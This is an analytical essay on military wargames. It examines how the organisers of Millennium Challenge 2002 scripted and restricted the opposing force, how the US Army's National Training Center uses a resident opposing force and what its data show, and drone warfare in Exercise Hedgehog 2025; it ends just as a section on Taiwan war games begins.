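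Control then changed the rule twice. Under the 28 July version, ground forces could move and had to accept combat but could not start a major fight, while red's ships had to stay where they were. A message sent at 3.40 the next morning let both sides move on land and at sea. It also stated that, on land, red would not initiate combat "but Blue may". Van Riper thought the changes confused people and distracted his staff but had only a minor effect on the assessment. He still advised against using any results from the night hours.

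Zenko instead writes that both sides could reposition at night but neither could attack. That is close to the land rule of 28 July, but it doesn't match the rule that replaced it. Van Riper's version is better supported because he reproduces the messages. Jones overstates the restriction on red by writing that after the restart American forces could initiate combat and red could not, without mentioning that the rule applied only at night.

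The two sides also had to meet different standards for their equipment. Red's planners had to document every weapon they asked for and received only what such an enemy could reasonably have in 2007, when the game was set. Blue had an airborne laser, two destroyers of a planned new class and an improved naval missile for shooting down ballistic missiles. Blue fired 117 of these missiles during the game, although the Navy did not expect to receive its first fifty until 2008.

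Van Riper records no explanation from control for the missiles. A game about future warfare has to include some equipment that does not exist yet, so giving blue a weapon a year ahead of schedule is not odd. The quantity matters more, because a defender with an unlimited supply of interceptors never has to choose which incoming missiles to let through, as one with only fifty would. Van Riper judged the simulation too crude to show how most of blue's future equipment had affected the assessment. He made an exception for missile defence, writing that nobody should draw any conclusions from its apparent success.

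Some other restrictions had practical causes. For the first two days, control stopped red from obscuring the relationship between the general and the Supreme Leader because blue had too few civilian agency officials to deal with the problem. Van Riper rated the effect significant. Red also asked to have terrorists shoot down an airliner carrying American troops on 27 July. Control refused because real operations elsewhere had left the computer that processed blue's deployment short of memory, and the computer could not stop or alter its run. Van Riper expected that refusal, together with a similar one the next day, to have a moderate to significant effect.

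### Orders round the red commander

By 29 July the live landings were close, but blue had not damaged red's air defences enough to make the landings safe. Control said blue had "not set conditions" for a forced entry. The exercise director began sending instructions about red's forces to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper.

The Army Times, as quoted by Fabius Maximus, identified the chief of staff as George Utter, a retired Army colonel. Utter's job was to turn Van Riper's decisions into orders in the simulation. He also worked full-time for Joint Forces Command, and his real superior was Smith, the exercise director. That morning, Van Riper gave his guidance for the day and then found Utter giving the staff different instructions.

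The messages that Van Riper reproduces show how the method worked. One from that afternoon lists red's anti-aircraft and coastal missile batteries and which of them had their radars switched on. An active radar gives away its position, so blue could find these batteries and strike them overnight. If the strikes did not destroy enough of them, control would switch off the survivors. A message that evening identified one battery, still working near the parachute aircraft's route, that would probably have to be turned off. It also referred to "aligning numbers on the objectives" so that blue would meet suitable odds on the ground.

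Zenko adds that control forbade red to fire on the marines' V-22 aircraft, which take off like helicopters and fly like aeroplanes, or on C-130 transports. Van Riper had expected the V-22s in the first wave and was ready to shoot them down, since their large propellers make them easy to track on radar. He complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character and that the real enemy would never have done what he did.

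Six days into the event, Van Riper told his team to follow Utter's orders and gave up command, but stayed as an adviser. He told the Army Times that he wanted to spare Utter from having to choose between his commander in the game and his employer.

Turning off a simulated battery let real paratroopers jump on time and did no harm to their training, but it also opened red's territory to blue's simulated forces, because the live drop and the simulated campaign were part of the same scenario. Kernan said at the briefing that he would prefer to run many such experiments purely in simulation, where the staff can stop, change something and try again. Van Riper rated this restriction "very significant", his highest rating, because from then on Bell's team no longer faced an enemy commander who made his own decisions.

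### Chemical weapons

On the same day, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if blue invaded the southern mainland. Smith refused, saying this did not match the persona the organisers had created for the red general. Van Riper objected that he was following the persona developed by the command's own experimentation staff, which clearly included a readiness to use chemical weapons against an invasion. Cash, who headed that staff, sided with Smith at the September briefing, saying such weapons made no sense for the character. Without the written persona, it is hard to tell who read it correctly.

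Utter, by then acting as red commander, asked again on 1 August. Control replied that the game was classified only as secret, and that blue's response would involve more highly classified matters. Two days later the senior mentor advising blue took charge of where red's chemical weapons were.

Kernan's third explanation was that the aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If red had contaminated the landing area with a persistent chemical, blue would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the live forces could do neither. He said Van Riper was "a pretty slick fellow" who knew exactly when the landings had to happen. Kernan's example doesn't quite fit sarin, which evaporates quickly and which armies class as non-persistent, but even a short delay could have used up much of the 36 hours.

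The timetable is the most convincing of the three reasons. If control had given that reason on 29 July, the record would have shown that a shortage of aircraft kept blue from testing its concepts against chemical weapons. The persona argument implied instead that red had made an unrealistic choice. Van Riper considered chemical weapons his most important means of offsetting blue's strengths and expected their loss to "significantly hamper" the assessment.

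Control also softened the outcome of a blue attack. On 5 August Bell chose to bomb the last chemical weapons store from the air, to avoid further casualties among his own troops, and control ruled that the bombs had destroyed all the weapons and hurt nobody. Van Riper thought this had a minimal effect on the assessment but saw it as a sign that the planners had not thought through the consequences. Kernan and Cash told reporters about a strike on a weapons site that would have spread its contents and killed civilians. Kernan blamed a specialist well below Bell's level, so it may have been a different strike. If it was the same one, the generals drew a lesson from harm that control had ruled did not happen.

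### Scripted raids, a surrender and a death

In August, control increasingly chose outcomes first and then filled in the steps leading to them. Early in the event, blue's special forces had planned a raid on a terrorist organisation and a fishing company linked to red. Bell praised it on 1 August as proof that operational net assessment could find small targets whose loss would make a large invasion unnecessary. According to Van Riper, blue had received the information directly from a special operations group inside the control cell, not from the operational net assessment database, and control later added material to the database so that it would appear to support the plan.

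Van Riper warned that counting the raid as evidence would damage the credibility of the results. At the September briefing, Cash said Bell had struggled to choose between a large conventional attack and a small strike on particular people, but that operational net assessment had persuaded him to choose the small strike. Cash seems to have meant this raid. If so, reporters heard about one of the experiment's clearest successes without learning where the information had come from.

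Also on 5 August, blue concluded that it could not gather enough force to attack all four of the disputed islands. Control told red to script a surrender on two of them so that blue could concentrate on planning and carrying out attacks on the others. Van Riper gave three possible explanations for the shortfall. The designers might have made red too strong from the start, operational net assessment might have failed to show blue where to concentrate its forces earlier, or the simulation might have left red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second would count against the concepts, and the surrender made it harder to find out which explanation was right. Van Riper rated the effect of the surrender as moderate by itself, and the cumulative effect of such scripting as very significant.

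The red general was also a target by then. From 1 August the opposing force entered his location in the simulation, where blue could look for him with its aircraft, satellites and other sensors, but blue failed to find him. From 5 August control scripted his location each day and arranged intelligence that would bring him and the terrorist leader together in one place, so that the scenario could reach its climax. American special forces killed him there on 9 August, as planned. Van Riper again rated this "very significant", and wrote that he could not see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess the concepts. The general's forces still controlled the southern mainland when the fighting ended.

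## Millennium Challenge 2002: was it rigged, and what did it show?

The dispute became public on 16 August 2002, the day after the event ended, when the Army Times reported on an e-mail Van Riper had sent to his colleagues before play ended. According to *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002), a wire story about that report, he called the event "almost entirely scripted" to ensure that blue won. He told Zenko that, after Unified Vision, he did not want the command to issue another press release with his name on it "validating a concept that had failed".

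His charge has three premises:

- Joint Forces Command promised free play.
- It then scripted the outcomes that mattered.
- It declared the concepts validated all the same.

The accusation that the command rigged the event can mean that the organisers decided who would win, or that they did so to get their concepts approved. Van Riper meant both, and told Zenko that the event was "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". The argument for rigging supports the first claim better than the second, because the organisers may have had other reasons for fixing the result.

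### The promise and the denials

Nobody disputes that Kernan promised free play. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript of the September briefing, he said of the phrase, "I used it, and I wished I hadn't." He explained that time, training areas and the supply of troops limit every exercise, so an opposing force can think freely but cannot act without constraint. He was right, but he should have told reporters this in July.

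The Defense Science Board had a more modest understanding of the promise than Van Riper did. It believed that red would have "a measure of free play" and that the organisers would document when and why they restricted it. The first premise holds in that weaker form.

Senior officers firmly denied that the exercise was rigged. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "I absolutely believe that it was not rigged." He also defended the cost, telling a briefing on 20 August that "the money was well spent", as Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, said, "I want to disabuse anybody of any notion that somehow the books were cooked." But Mayer also conceded to the Army Times that "in anything this size, certain things are scripted", as quoted in the commentary *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*. He meant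 that the organisers had to set some events in advance so that thousands of people could act together.

In its final report, quoted by Zenko, the command went further and admitted that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". It said this scripting had ensured a blue victory and set up transition operations, the phase after the main fighting.

That settles the second premise, but it also gives the organisers an innocent motive. The event had to take Bell's staff through every phase of a campaign, and they could not practise the later phases while still fighting for the coast. Zenko writes that the command had concluded "the opposite" of what Pace and Mayer said. He is right if they were denying that the organisers had fixed the result, but the final report doesn't contradict them if they were only denying that anyone had fixed it to win approval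 for the concepts.

Van Riper's phrase "almost entirely scripted" exaggerates for the first five days, when he commanded red under restrictions and sank blue's fleet. It is more accurate for the last 18 of the event's 23 days, starting on 29 July, when the exercise director began directing red's forces. Blue's staff still made real decisions during that period, but the organisers chose red's important moves.

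### What the command said it had validated

The claims of success changed within weeks. In August, according to Zenko, officials stressed that the event had validated all eleven of its major concepts. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, say that Mayer claimed the three main concepts had been validated, and that this drove Van Riper to go public. The timing of the e-mail makes that motive doubtful. Both writers had ties to the red side. Gary Anderson played on Van Riper's team, and Dave Dilegge belonged to the Defense Adaptive Red Team, a Pentagon group that supported the event.

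By 17 September Kernan was claiming less. He said the command had sent forward only two of its four primary concepts as "sort of certified". One was the standing joint force headquarters, a permanent team of about 55 specialists that a commander can quickly build into a wartime staff. The other was a group that brings civilian agencies into military planning. He said effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and the tools for operational net assessment did not exist. Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002) reported the same division, with two concepts deserving "immediate investment" and others needing more work.

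The case for the standing headquarters depends little on how red played. The Army corps that had prepared for eighteen months to lead blue left for Afghanistan in June. The command sent the standing team to Bell's III Corps with less than two weeks' notice, and Kernan said that the new staff did in days what had taken weeks or months. A communications system costing about $500,000 also worked well, keeping the blue commander in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while he flew from Norfolk to the command ship Coronado, apart from a break of about fifteen minutes. Switching off a red missile battery doesn't invalidate either result, but neither shows how the staff or the equipment would perform under attack.

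The main concept, rapid decisive operations, depended on red much more. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, reported the command's analysts' hypothesis that a headquarters of the new kind, using operational net assessment and effects-based operations, would enable the American force of 2007 to conduct rapid decisive operations against "a determined 2007 enemy". By Kernan's account, two of those elements weren't ready. After 29 July, the exercise also lacked a determined enemy.

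Myers, an analyst at U.S. Joint Forces Command, admitted that American forces could not yet conduct such operations on the desired scale, but predicted that they could within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the command's recommendations. Millennium Challenge 2002 was poor evidence for that prediction. The command still called it "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" in the summary of its final report.

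The third premise is therefore accurate about August but overstated about the command's later position. The command's definition of success, which Van Riper copied from its analysis plan into *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, is a more telling sign of bias. The experiment would succeed through "validation", "refinement", "modification" or "revision" of rapid decisive operations, but not through rejection. Myers likewise sorted the concepts into those that merited investment now and those that needed refinement. Cash told reporters that he worked hard to make concepts fail and that some had ended up in a pile of good ideas "that just didn't make it". He may well have meant it, but the definition did not allow for discarding rapid decisive operations.

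### Whether red won through faults in the simulation

The loss of eighteen ships is a poor forecast of a real battle because the ships were close to shore and their defences were disabled. But other faults in the simulation hurt red. Van Riper wrote that it did not properly represent equipment meant to protect his best anti-aircraft missiles, which left them more exposed to precision weapons. Links between the simulation and real-world systems also restricted when he could launch ballistic missiles. Nobody reran the battle with the faults on both sides corrected, so there is no way to say how much they favoured red overall.

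Red's early success counted against operational net assessment, one of the concepts under test, regardless of how many ships sank. The concept was supposed to let blue "see all, know all", as Cash put it, and he told reporters that "obviously, it failed", because the staff did not see the attack coming. He blamed the immature state of the concept and the planning methods that the staff had brought with them. The commentator in *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* instead treats the staff's surprise as another fault of the simulation. But moving the fleet over the horizon, though it might have saved ships, would not have warned the staff of the attack.

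Stories told online have confused the technical argument. People who dismiss red's victory sometimes claim that its motorcycle couriers delivered orders instantly and that its small boats fired missiles too heavy for them to carry. Admirers of Van Riper also exaggerate the boats' role. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* credits explosive-laden speedboats with sinking all nineteen ships, and adds 20,000 casualties, though the released table of losses has no casualty figure. The U.S. Naval Institute, working from leaks in 2002, wrote only that the attackers were "presumably" small boats. The missiles came from land, aircraft and commercial ships, so removing any boats with impossible loads would probably change few of the losses.

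The objection about couriers is more reasonable. Motorcycle couriers are much slower than radio, as the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out, so a simulation that ignored the delay would help red in a running battle. Ignoring it would matter less for the attack of 27 July, which red had rehearsed the day before and could start with one code word. In Zenko's summary of the final report, the command attributed the surprise largely to blue's reliance on familiar, well-practised American tactics, and its explanation involved neither boats nor couriers.

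### Restarting, training and proof

Restarting was defensible, provided the analysts kept the first result. Pace argued that the organisers could leave a team killed on the first day idle for the next thirteen, or revive it and get "13 more days' worth of experiment". His argument would hold even if no paratroopers had been waiting, since a blue team with no fleet produces no further evidence about its headquarters or planning. The command did keep the first result, but Jones found that it rated the loss of an entire carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

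Zenko describes only one refloating, but Anderson and Dilegge say control restored the fleet several times, each time removing some of red's capabilities, until blue could survive. They also say control broke a promise to note the earlier runs in the analysis. If there were several refloatings, a list of the capabilities red had to lose before blue could survive would have been one of the event's most useful results.

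Scripting was defensible for training. Cash compared the event with the Army's National Training Center, where individual soldiers in the opposing force fight freely but their commander creates the conditions that the visiting unit needs. About a fifth of the participating forces were live, according to Jones, and they needed to jump, land and drive regardless of what the simulated enemy tried to do.

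Some scripting was reasonable even for the experiment. Kernan said control had forced blue into a risky raid before it was ready, to see how quickly the commander could gather intelligence, decide and get a plan down to the troops. The raid's success mattered less. Organisers can script a situation and still learn how fast a staff plans, provided they don't interfere with the staff's response.

A scripted victory cannot show whether the staff's plan would have won. Kernan's general reply was that Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were an exercise. But this distinction supports Van Riper's criticism, because much of an experiment's evidence comes from how an untested concept fares against an enemy that is free to act.

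The Defense Science Board concluded that the event was "more demonstration than experiment", with events orchestrated in a way that "precluded free play". This verdict was not wholly independent of Van Riper, whose concerns the Board cited when introducing it. But the Board had also heard from the command's representatives, who said that they needed to involve red teams earlier, before people had invested large sums of money, their egos and their careers in a concept. According to the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), the head of the command also initiated an outside review of the results of Millennium Challenge and of the plans for later experiments, which suggests that the command wanted more than approval.

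The scripted weeks can't refute the concept either, because organisers who script an end state also decide how much of the enemy is left in it. This weakens Task & Purpose's argument that the real lesson was the survival of red's regime despite all the restrictions on its forces.

### Anderson and Dilegge's six rules

Anderson and Dilegge drew six rules from the event and accused the command of breaking every one:

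- Do not combine a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise.
- Do not let the people whose concept is on trial run the game.
- Do not let them analyse it.
- Never claim that a single wargame has validated anything.
- Make a major game part of a programme lasting at least a year.
- Be wary of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people who attach pet projects to the event.

Cash provided some of the evidence for the second rule when he told reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and his office had designed the experiment. He didn't present this as a problem. But under that arrangement, even an honest ruling against red looks suspect, and people are less likely to challenge a mistaken one.

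The charge is weaker on the fifth rule. Kernan counted 39 earlier trials over two years, and Anderson and Dilegge also mention many preparatory events. Their complaint is that the command ignored the results, including those of a rehearsal in which Van Riper led red. They also write that independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller tests and that the command got rid of the analysts. They cite no document for this claim, which would be the most damaging fact in the affair if true.

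The fourth rule would have applied even if nobody had restricted the red team. If Van Riper had played freely for three weeks and lost, the command would have learned only that its concepts could beat one commander once, in one scenario, using several weapons that did not yet exist.

### Bell, the documents and Iraq

Bell, the officer who lost most visibly, became one of the leading advocates of red teaming. He told Zenko that red had "sunk my damn navy" and called the experience a "watershed 'eureka' moment" for the practice. He was soon promoted to four-star general, and by his own estimate set up at least twenty red teams while commanding in Europe and Korea.

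The documents took much longer to have any effect. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's senior leaders and, he told Zenko, received no response. Kernan said in September 2002 that he had read it and wanted to compare it point by point with the command's own view. The command's 752-page final report became public in 2010 according to Zenko, or in 2012 according to Jones. Van Riper's report took even longer to come out, and five agencies reviewed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Some secrecy was reasonable for an event involving future weapons, but the command's admission that it had scripted the end state reveals nothing about them. For eight years or more, the public had only Van Riper's accusation and the officials' denials.

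Writers have often connected the exercise with the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, as did officials at the time. Zenko says most participants thought the scenario resembled an invasion plan then being prepared, and Jones found a note in which Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, asked Kernan what he had learned "that we ought to apply to Iraq".

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times goes further, claiming that the Pentagon treated the event as a vindication of Rumsfeld's reforms and launched the invasion "on that basis". Neither Zenko nor Jones produces a document to support this, and planners were already refining the invasion plan that summer, before the event had any results. A fair report of red's victory might have made some planners more cautious, but nothing released so far shows that it would have changed the decision to invade.

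The event also did not predict the insurgency that followed the invasion. Task & Purpose says that Van Riper "fought as an insurgency", but Kernan said red relied mainly on conventional forces. A missile strike on a fleet also has little in common with years of roadside bombs. The phase most relevant to the occupation was the transition after the fighting, which blue reached through a victory that the organisers had scripted. At least one product of the event did reach General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion. Kernan said in September 2002 that Franks was already installing the airborne planning system in his own aircraft.

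## Field exercises in which the opposing force is expected to win

The US Army's National Training Center, at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, keeps a resident opposing force that usually beats the units sent to fight it. The Army has run these exercises since the early 1980s and regards the defeats as good training. The opposing force knows the ground, and visiting units spend hours afterward working out why they lost. This arrangement makes defeat easier to accept than it was in Millennium Challenge 2002, which tested the sponsor's own concepts, but it also makes the results harder to use as evidence about war.

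### How the centre works

Major General Paul Gorman set out the idea in 1976. *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center*, an official history (Chapman, 1992), explains that senior officers believed the Warsaw Pact had more troops than the United States and roughly equal technology, and hoped that better training would make up the difference. Army bases at home had too little room for a battalion to manoeuvre and no objective way to judge how well it had fought. The first battalions to train at Fort Irwin, in October 1981, had to split up and fight each other because the permanent opposing force did not start work until January 1982.

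By 1985 that force had about 1,500 soldiers. They played a Soviet motorised rifle regiment, using Soviet tactics and American vehicles altered to look Soviet, according to *National Training Center's Potential Has Not Been Realized* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Visiting units fought about eight kinds of battle in 14 days, by day and night, while repairing their own vehicles and evacuating their own casualties. The Army had spent more than $385 million developing the centre, and each visit cost a unit another $4 million to $6 million, mainly for transport.

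Soldiers and vehicles carry lasers and sensors that register direct fire, so a crew knows at once when an enemy gunner has hit it. The Army has since replaced the original equipment, but the principle is the same. The National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025) normally requires anyone whose equipment fails to stop training until it works. Every company-sized group in the manoeuvre area has at least one trained observer, who coaches the unit and adjudicates engagements. The equipment also distorts the exercise slightly. For example, crews are not allowed to cover the sensors with camouflage nets, which keeps the scoring fair but can leave a vehicle easier to see than it would be in war.

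After each battle the unit holds an after-action review, a discussion guided by observers in which the people who fought work out what happened and why. In 1985 the centre had 126 observers, eight mobile cameras and another camera on a mountain top, and it recorded the unit's radio traffic. The observers picked out the moments that had decided the battle and showed them on a display of both sides' positions, so that the leaders could trace the result to their own decisions. The unit then took home videotaped summaries, maps of its movements and a diagnosis to guide later training.

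A commander who loses at Fort Irwin can still blame the umpire or accuse the opposing force of cheating, but his own orders are recorded and played back to him.

### Who wins, and why

The best figures on winning and losing come from the research organisation RAND. In *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, Goldsmith and Hodges (1987) reviewed the written feedback given to 17 visiting task forces on 113 battles in the mid-1980s. They judged whether each attack had succeeded and whether the attacker had found the defender's positions beforehand. They could not tell how good the reconnaissance had been in 17 battles. The other 96 came out as follows.

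| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing force | Good | 28 | 26 |
| Opposing force | Poor | 5 | 0 |
| Visiting unit | Good | 13 | 9 |
| Visiting unit | Poor | 50 | 4 |

The opposing force succeeded in 26 of its 33 attacks (79 per cent), and the visitors in 13 of their 63 (21 per cent). Most of the other attacks clearly failed, and the rest ended in standoffs.

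Much of the gap seems to come from scouting. The opposing force had good information before 85 per cent of its attacks, against 21 per cent for the visitors. If the visitors had scouted as well as their opponents, and had still won at their own rates in the table, they would have succeeded in about 60 per cent of their attacks. That estimate rests on only 13 well-scouted attacks and assumes that good scouting caused the wins. Goldsmith and Hodges doubted that the link arose simply because good units both scout and fight well, since most units had both successes and failures, but they admitted that they could not prove causation.

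Another weakness of the method is that observers wrote the feedback after the battle, when they knew who had won, so a defeat may have made the earlier scouting look worse. Goldsmith and Hodges partly addressed this by having observers of about fifty battles answer specific questions, on cards, about what the scouts had located. The answers supported the original finding. Visiting units had found the main targets, such as enemy positions and obstacles, only about half the time.

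Goldsmith and Hodges also warned readers not to compare the two sides directly. All the opposing force's attacks were deliberate, with time to prepare, whereas some of the visitors' attacks were hasty. This difference does not explain the gap, because the visitors did no better in deliberate attacks, winning 9 of 45. Goldsmith and Hodges attributed much of the opposing force's success to its constant practice and its knowledge of the situation. Active units based in the United States trained at Fort Irwin or its sister centre in Louisiana only about once every 18 months. The opposing force's scouts also had wheeled vehicles, which American heavy battalions lacked.

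Some of the opposing force's habits would work anywhere. In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3*, Rosenberger, a US Army colonel, writes that the force spends most of its available time preparing for battle rather than planning it. After the regimental commander issues his order, his subordinates take a ten-minute break, then explain the order back to him so that he can check that they have understood it. A visiting battalion can copy these habits at its home base, but not the familiarity with the terrain that the opposing force has gained from years of driving through the same valleys.

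In a RAND study, *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, Grossman (1994) concluded that battalion staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans, managing preparations and influencing a battle once it had begun. A team from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command reported that most visiting brigades and task forces could not carry out reconnaissance or stop the enemy's. When different units fail at the same task, the cause is less likely to be a few weak commanders than shared doctrine or training. Goldsmith and Hodges found that the Army's manuals gave reconnaissance little emphasis and its courses gave it little time.

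### Whether the visitors learn

GAO found many of the same faults in assessments from 1982 and 1985. Commanders used their scouts badly, soldiers talked too long on the radio, and units sent vital information in a form that helped the enemy. These repeated faults do not necessarily show a failure to learn, because the people had changed. Officials at the centre said that some of the recent faults were less severe, though GAO lacked the data to check. They also said that units on a second visit coped better with radio jamming, knew more doctrine and involved key staff more fully in planning.

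Some commanders changed how they trained at home. One infantry battalion had taught its soldiers how to breach a barrier but had not made them do it. After Fort Irwin, its commander had them practise breaching.

Thirteen years later the auditors found that many units were arriving less prepared than before. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) drew on a survey of the 123 active battalions that had used the Army's three combat training centres in fiscal year 1998. Of the 96 that replied, 47 per cent said they had been only somewhat or marginally ready for battalion-level tasks. Infantry battalions going to the Louisiana centre brought an average of 42 of their 54 authorised rifle squads, many with six soldiers instead of nine. At Fort Irwin, about 15 per cent of tank and fighting-vehicle crews missed training on an average day because their borrowed vehicles had broken down. Units that lost under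 these conditions may have lost as much because of staffing and spare parts as because of tactics.

Units also retained less of what they learned because trained soldiers soon moved to other posts, and those who stayed often had little chance to practise again. GAO concluded that the Army did not know how much the centres were improving its units and leaders, although it was spending about $1 billion a year on training there.

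The 1991 Gulf War is poor evidence that training at Fort Irwin prepared troops for combat, although Chapman suggests it settled the question. Training officials had no final count but were confident that most of the troops sent to Saudi Arabia had trained there, and American forces performed outstandingly in a desert against an enemy with Soviet equipment. But the quick victory had many possible causes, and nobody could compare these troops with a similar force that had not trained at Fort Irwin.

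Defeats at the centres have been more clearly useful as a check on what units report about themselves. In another review, GAO compared seven battalions' readiness reports and home-station evaluations with their performance at the training centres, and all seven did worse than those records implied. Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror*, a more recent analysis by two Army officers of 56 cavalry battles at Fort Irwin, found practically no correlation (−0.009) between a unit's reported training proficiency and the observers' scores. Units with more experienced leaders and better-maintained equipment tended to do better.

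The centre itself may cause part of that missing correlation. The officers point out that those running the exercise often adjust the intensity of the opposing force to suit the visitors' proficiency. A much stronger battalion can then score about the same as a weak one because it faces a harder enemy. For the same reason, a steady rate of defeat over the years wouldn't show that visiting units had stopped improving.

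### Why the Army accepts defeat

When a battalion loses at Fort Irwin, no weapon loses its funding and no headquarters has to withdraw a doctrine. The opposing force's position doesn't depend on winning either, since it will stay to face the next visiting unit. In its 2003 review, the Defense Science Board wrote that red teaming "is not a win or lose game" and that blue should leave with sharper skills or sturdier solutions. That principle is much easier to accept when an exercise trains blue than when it tests a weapon or doctrine.

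The Army spent more than $76 million on the centre's instruments and told Congress that they would also measure the effectiveness of units, weapons, tactics and doctrine. The data proved too poor for that. The system lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches, missed some shots and hits, and displayed some working vehicles as destroyed. In 1984 the Army organisation responsible for drawing lessons called the digital tapes nearly worthless for analysis.

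There were other obstacles besides poor instruments. In December 1983 the same organisation successfully tested a way to measure performance in one of the eight kinds of battle, then abandoned the work. Its later officials told GAO that they did not know why, but guessed that the results had looked too much like a record of which units succeeded and failed. They said the Army did not want to compare units because commanders might then hide known weaknesses. Officials at the centre blamed a lack of resources and said that another organisation had taken over the task.

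If the guess is right, the Army protected honest training partly by not scoring units. This trade-off is reasonable, but it helps explain why auditors in 1986 and 1999 could not establish how much the training achieved. To get around this problem, *A Clearer Mirror* proposes that the centres collect the same measures from every unit and anonymise them immediately, so that the figures could not affect anyone's evaluation.

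The proposal suggests that commanders do not feel safe failing. *Moments that Matter*, a post on The Company Leader, a site for junior officers, describes an expectation that great units and leaders succeed at Fort Irwin, and asks what would happen if failure were an option. In *As The Command, I Will* (2025), Colonel Ethan Diven describes commanders who try to sprint through all fourteen days, sleep badly, and are unsure where to place themselves during the fight. These accounts, like the Army's earlier worry about hidden weaknesses, are evidence of pressure to look good. They do not show that losing to the opposing force has ended careers, though commanders could fear that even if it has not.

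### Limits on a force that usually wins

Organisers restrict the opposing force even in these exercises. In 1999 all three centres routinely limited its chemical weapons, mines, obstacles, artillery and tactics, because so many visiting units were unprepared. Its commander needed permission to exceed the artillery limit. At night, its scouts could use artillery to destroy only a set number of vehicles, so that the visiting unit had enough left to begin its mission in the morning.

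Officials defended the limits as a trade-off that let unprepared units meet some of their training objectives. GAO accepted that this made sense but thought it left units unprepared for the hardest threats. One Army official said that easier conditions had hidden serious weaknesses, so many commanders went home with too high an opinion of their units. This can happen even when nobody intends to protect a programme.

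On their cards, Goldsmith and Hodges asked the observer whether steps taken to improve the training had affected the result of the battle and, if so, whether the effect was small or large. An analyst could then tell which results not to treat as those of a fair fight.

Some current restrictions have nothing to do with the visiting unit's ability. For instance, opposing soldiers may not enter or tamper with vehicles that carry signals-intelligence equipment, because the equipment is classified. The restriction is sensible, but it means that a visiting unit won't find out at Fort Irwin what happens when an enemy searches such a vehicle.

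### Expert at one battlefield

A skilled opposing force can also become very good at fighting the wrong kind of war. In 1999 Fort Irwin and the centre in Germany still largely used a Soviet threat model from the 1970s, although the Army had by then sent troops to Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia. Fort Irwin had no urban fighting and usually confined civilians to one roadblock, while the Louisiana centre included fighting in towns, terrorism, local officials and the press. Fort Irwin's commanding general thought potential enemies had learned from the Gulf War that they could not beat American forces on open ground, so future wars would move into cities. The Army planned to change the opposing forces' tactics and scenarios at all the centres by the end of 2000.

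Mock battles in the desert could still reveal faults that mattered elsewhere. In The Dupuy Institute's *NTC Exercise* (2017), an observer recalls a rotation in about 2000 in which an air mobile brigade tried to land behind an opposing force that was ready for it, lost a number of helicopters and had to stop. The writer gathers that American forces tried the same thing outside Baghdad in 2003, with similar results. He may mean the helicopter attack near Karbala that March, in which Iraqi ground fire damaged most of the aircraft. That was a gunship raid rather than a troop landing, so the comparison is loose, but in both cases the helicopters flew into a defence that was ready for them.

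Most American units do not regularly face a realistic drone threat until they reach a training centre, according to *RAND Warns U.S. Army Counter-Drone Training Falls Short of Operational Needs*, C-UAS Hub's summary of a RAND study. RAND recommended giving opposing forces their own drones and including counter-drone defence in unit training at every level. A unit that first faces drones at Fort Irwin has to learn the basics during the fortnight meant for practising brigade-level combat.

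### Exercise Hedgehog 2025

In Exercise Hedgehog 2025, in Estonia, the opposing side included Ukrainian drone operators who had learned drone warfare in a real war. Press reports in early 2026 said that a small team had put two battalions out of action in a day.

How much we can infer about a real battle from this result depends on what "out of action" meant and who decided it. A battalion has several hundred soldiers and can stop functioning long before it loses most of them. Goldsmith and Hodges counted an attacking force as beaten when it had no coherent combat power left, even if many individuals survived. An umpire might apply that test, or might remove a battalion because drones had found its command post. Both rulings would be reported the same way, despite very different amounts of damage.

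Drones are also harder to score than tank guns. A laser can show that a gunner aimed correctly, but when a practice drone reaches a vehicle, someone has to judge whether an armed one would have got through the jamming, exploded and disabled its target. Suppose umpires count 40 such arrivals as 40 destroyed vehicles. If half the drones would have failed in war, the true loss is 20, and it could be lower still if peacetime rules kept the defenders from using their jammers. Umpires can also underestimate a strike's effect, since a drone that only damages a vehicle may pin down the crews who come to recover it.

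How easily the operators found their targets would be a more reliable finding. Drone video can show whether troops left their vehicles in the open or gathered around a command post, without any assumptions about warheads. A battalion could correct those mistakes even if the umpires had been far too generous to red.

The Ukrainians' experience distorts the result less than the resident force's local knowledge does at Fort Irwin. Russia's operators have been fighting the same drone war, so an Estonian or allied battalion could well meet opponents with similar experience. An American battalion is unlikely to meet an enemy who knows the battlefield as well as the resident force knows the Mojave, unless that enemy is defending his own country. To show whether the battalions lost through inexperience or a deeper weakness, they would have to face the same team again after reviewing the first defeat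 and training to hide, disperse and jam.

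## War games about Taiwan: defeats that were made public

General John Hyten told a defence-industry audience on 26 July 2021 that a new joint concept had "failed miserably" against red in a game in October 2020. He was then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces. He volunteered the admission and gave red the credit.

Other American officials and analysts have described losing such games, mostly to China and often over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Their openness contrasts with the secrecy that followed Millennium Challenge 2002. But outsiders cannot check a classified game, and a sponsor can benefit from a public defeat as well as from a scripted victory.

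### The October 2020 game

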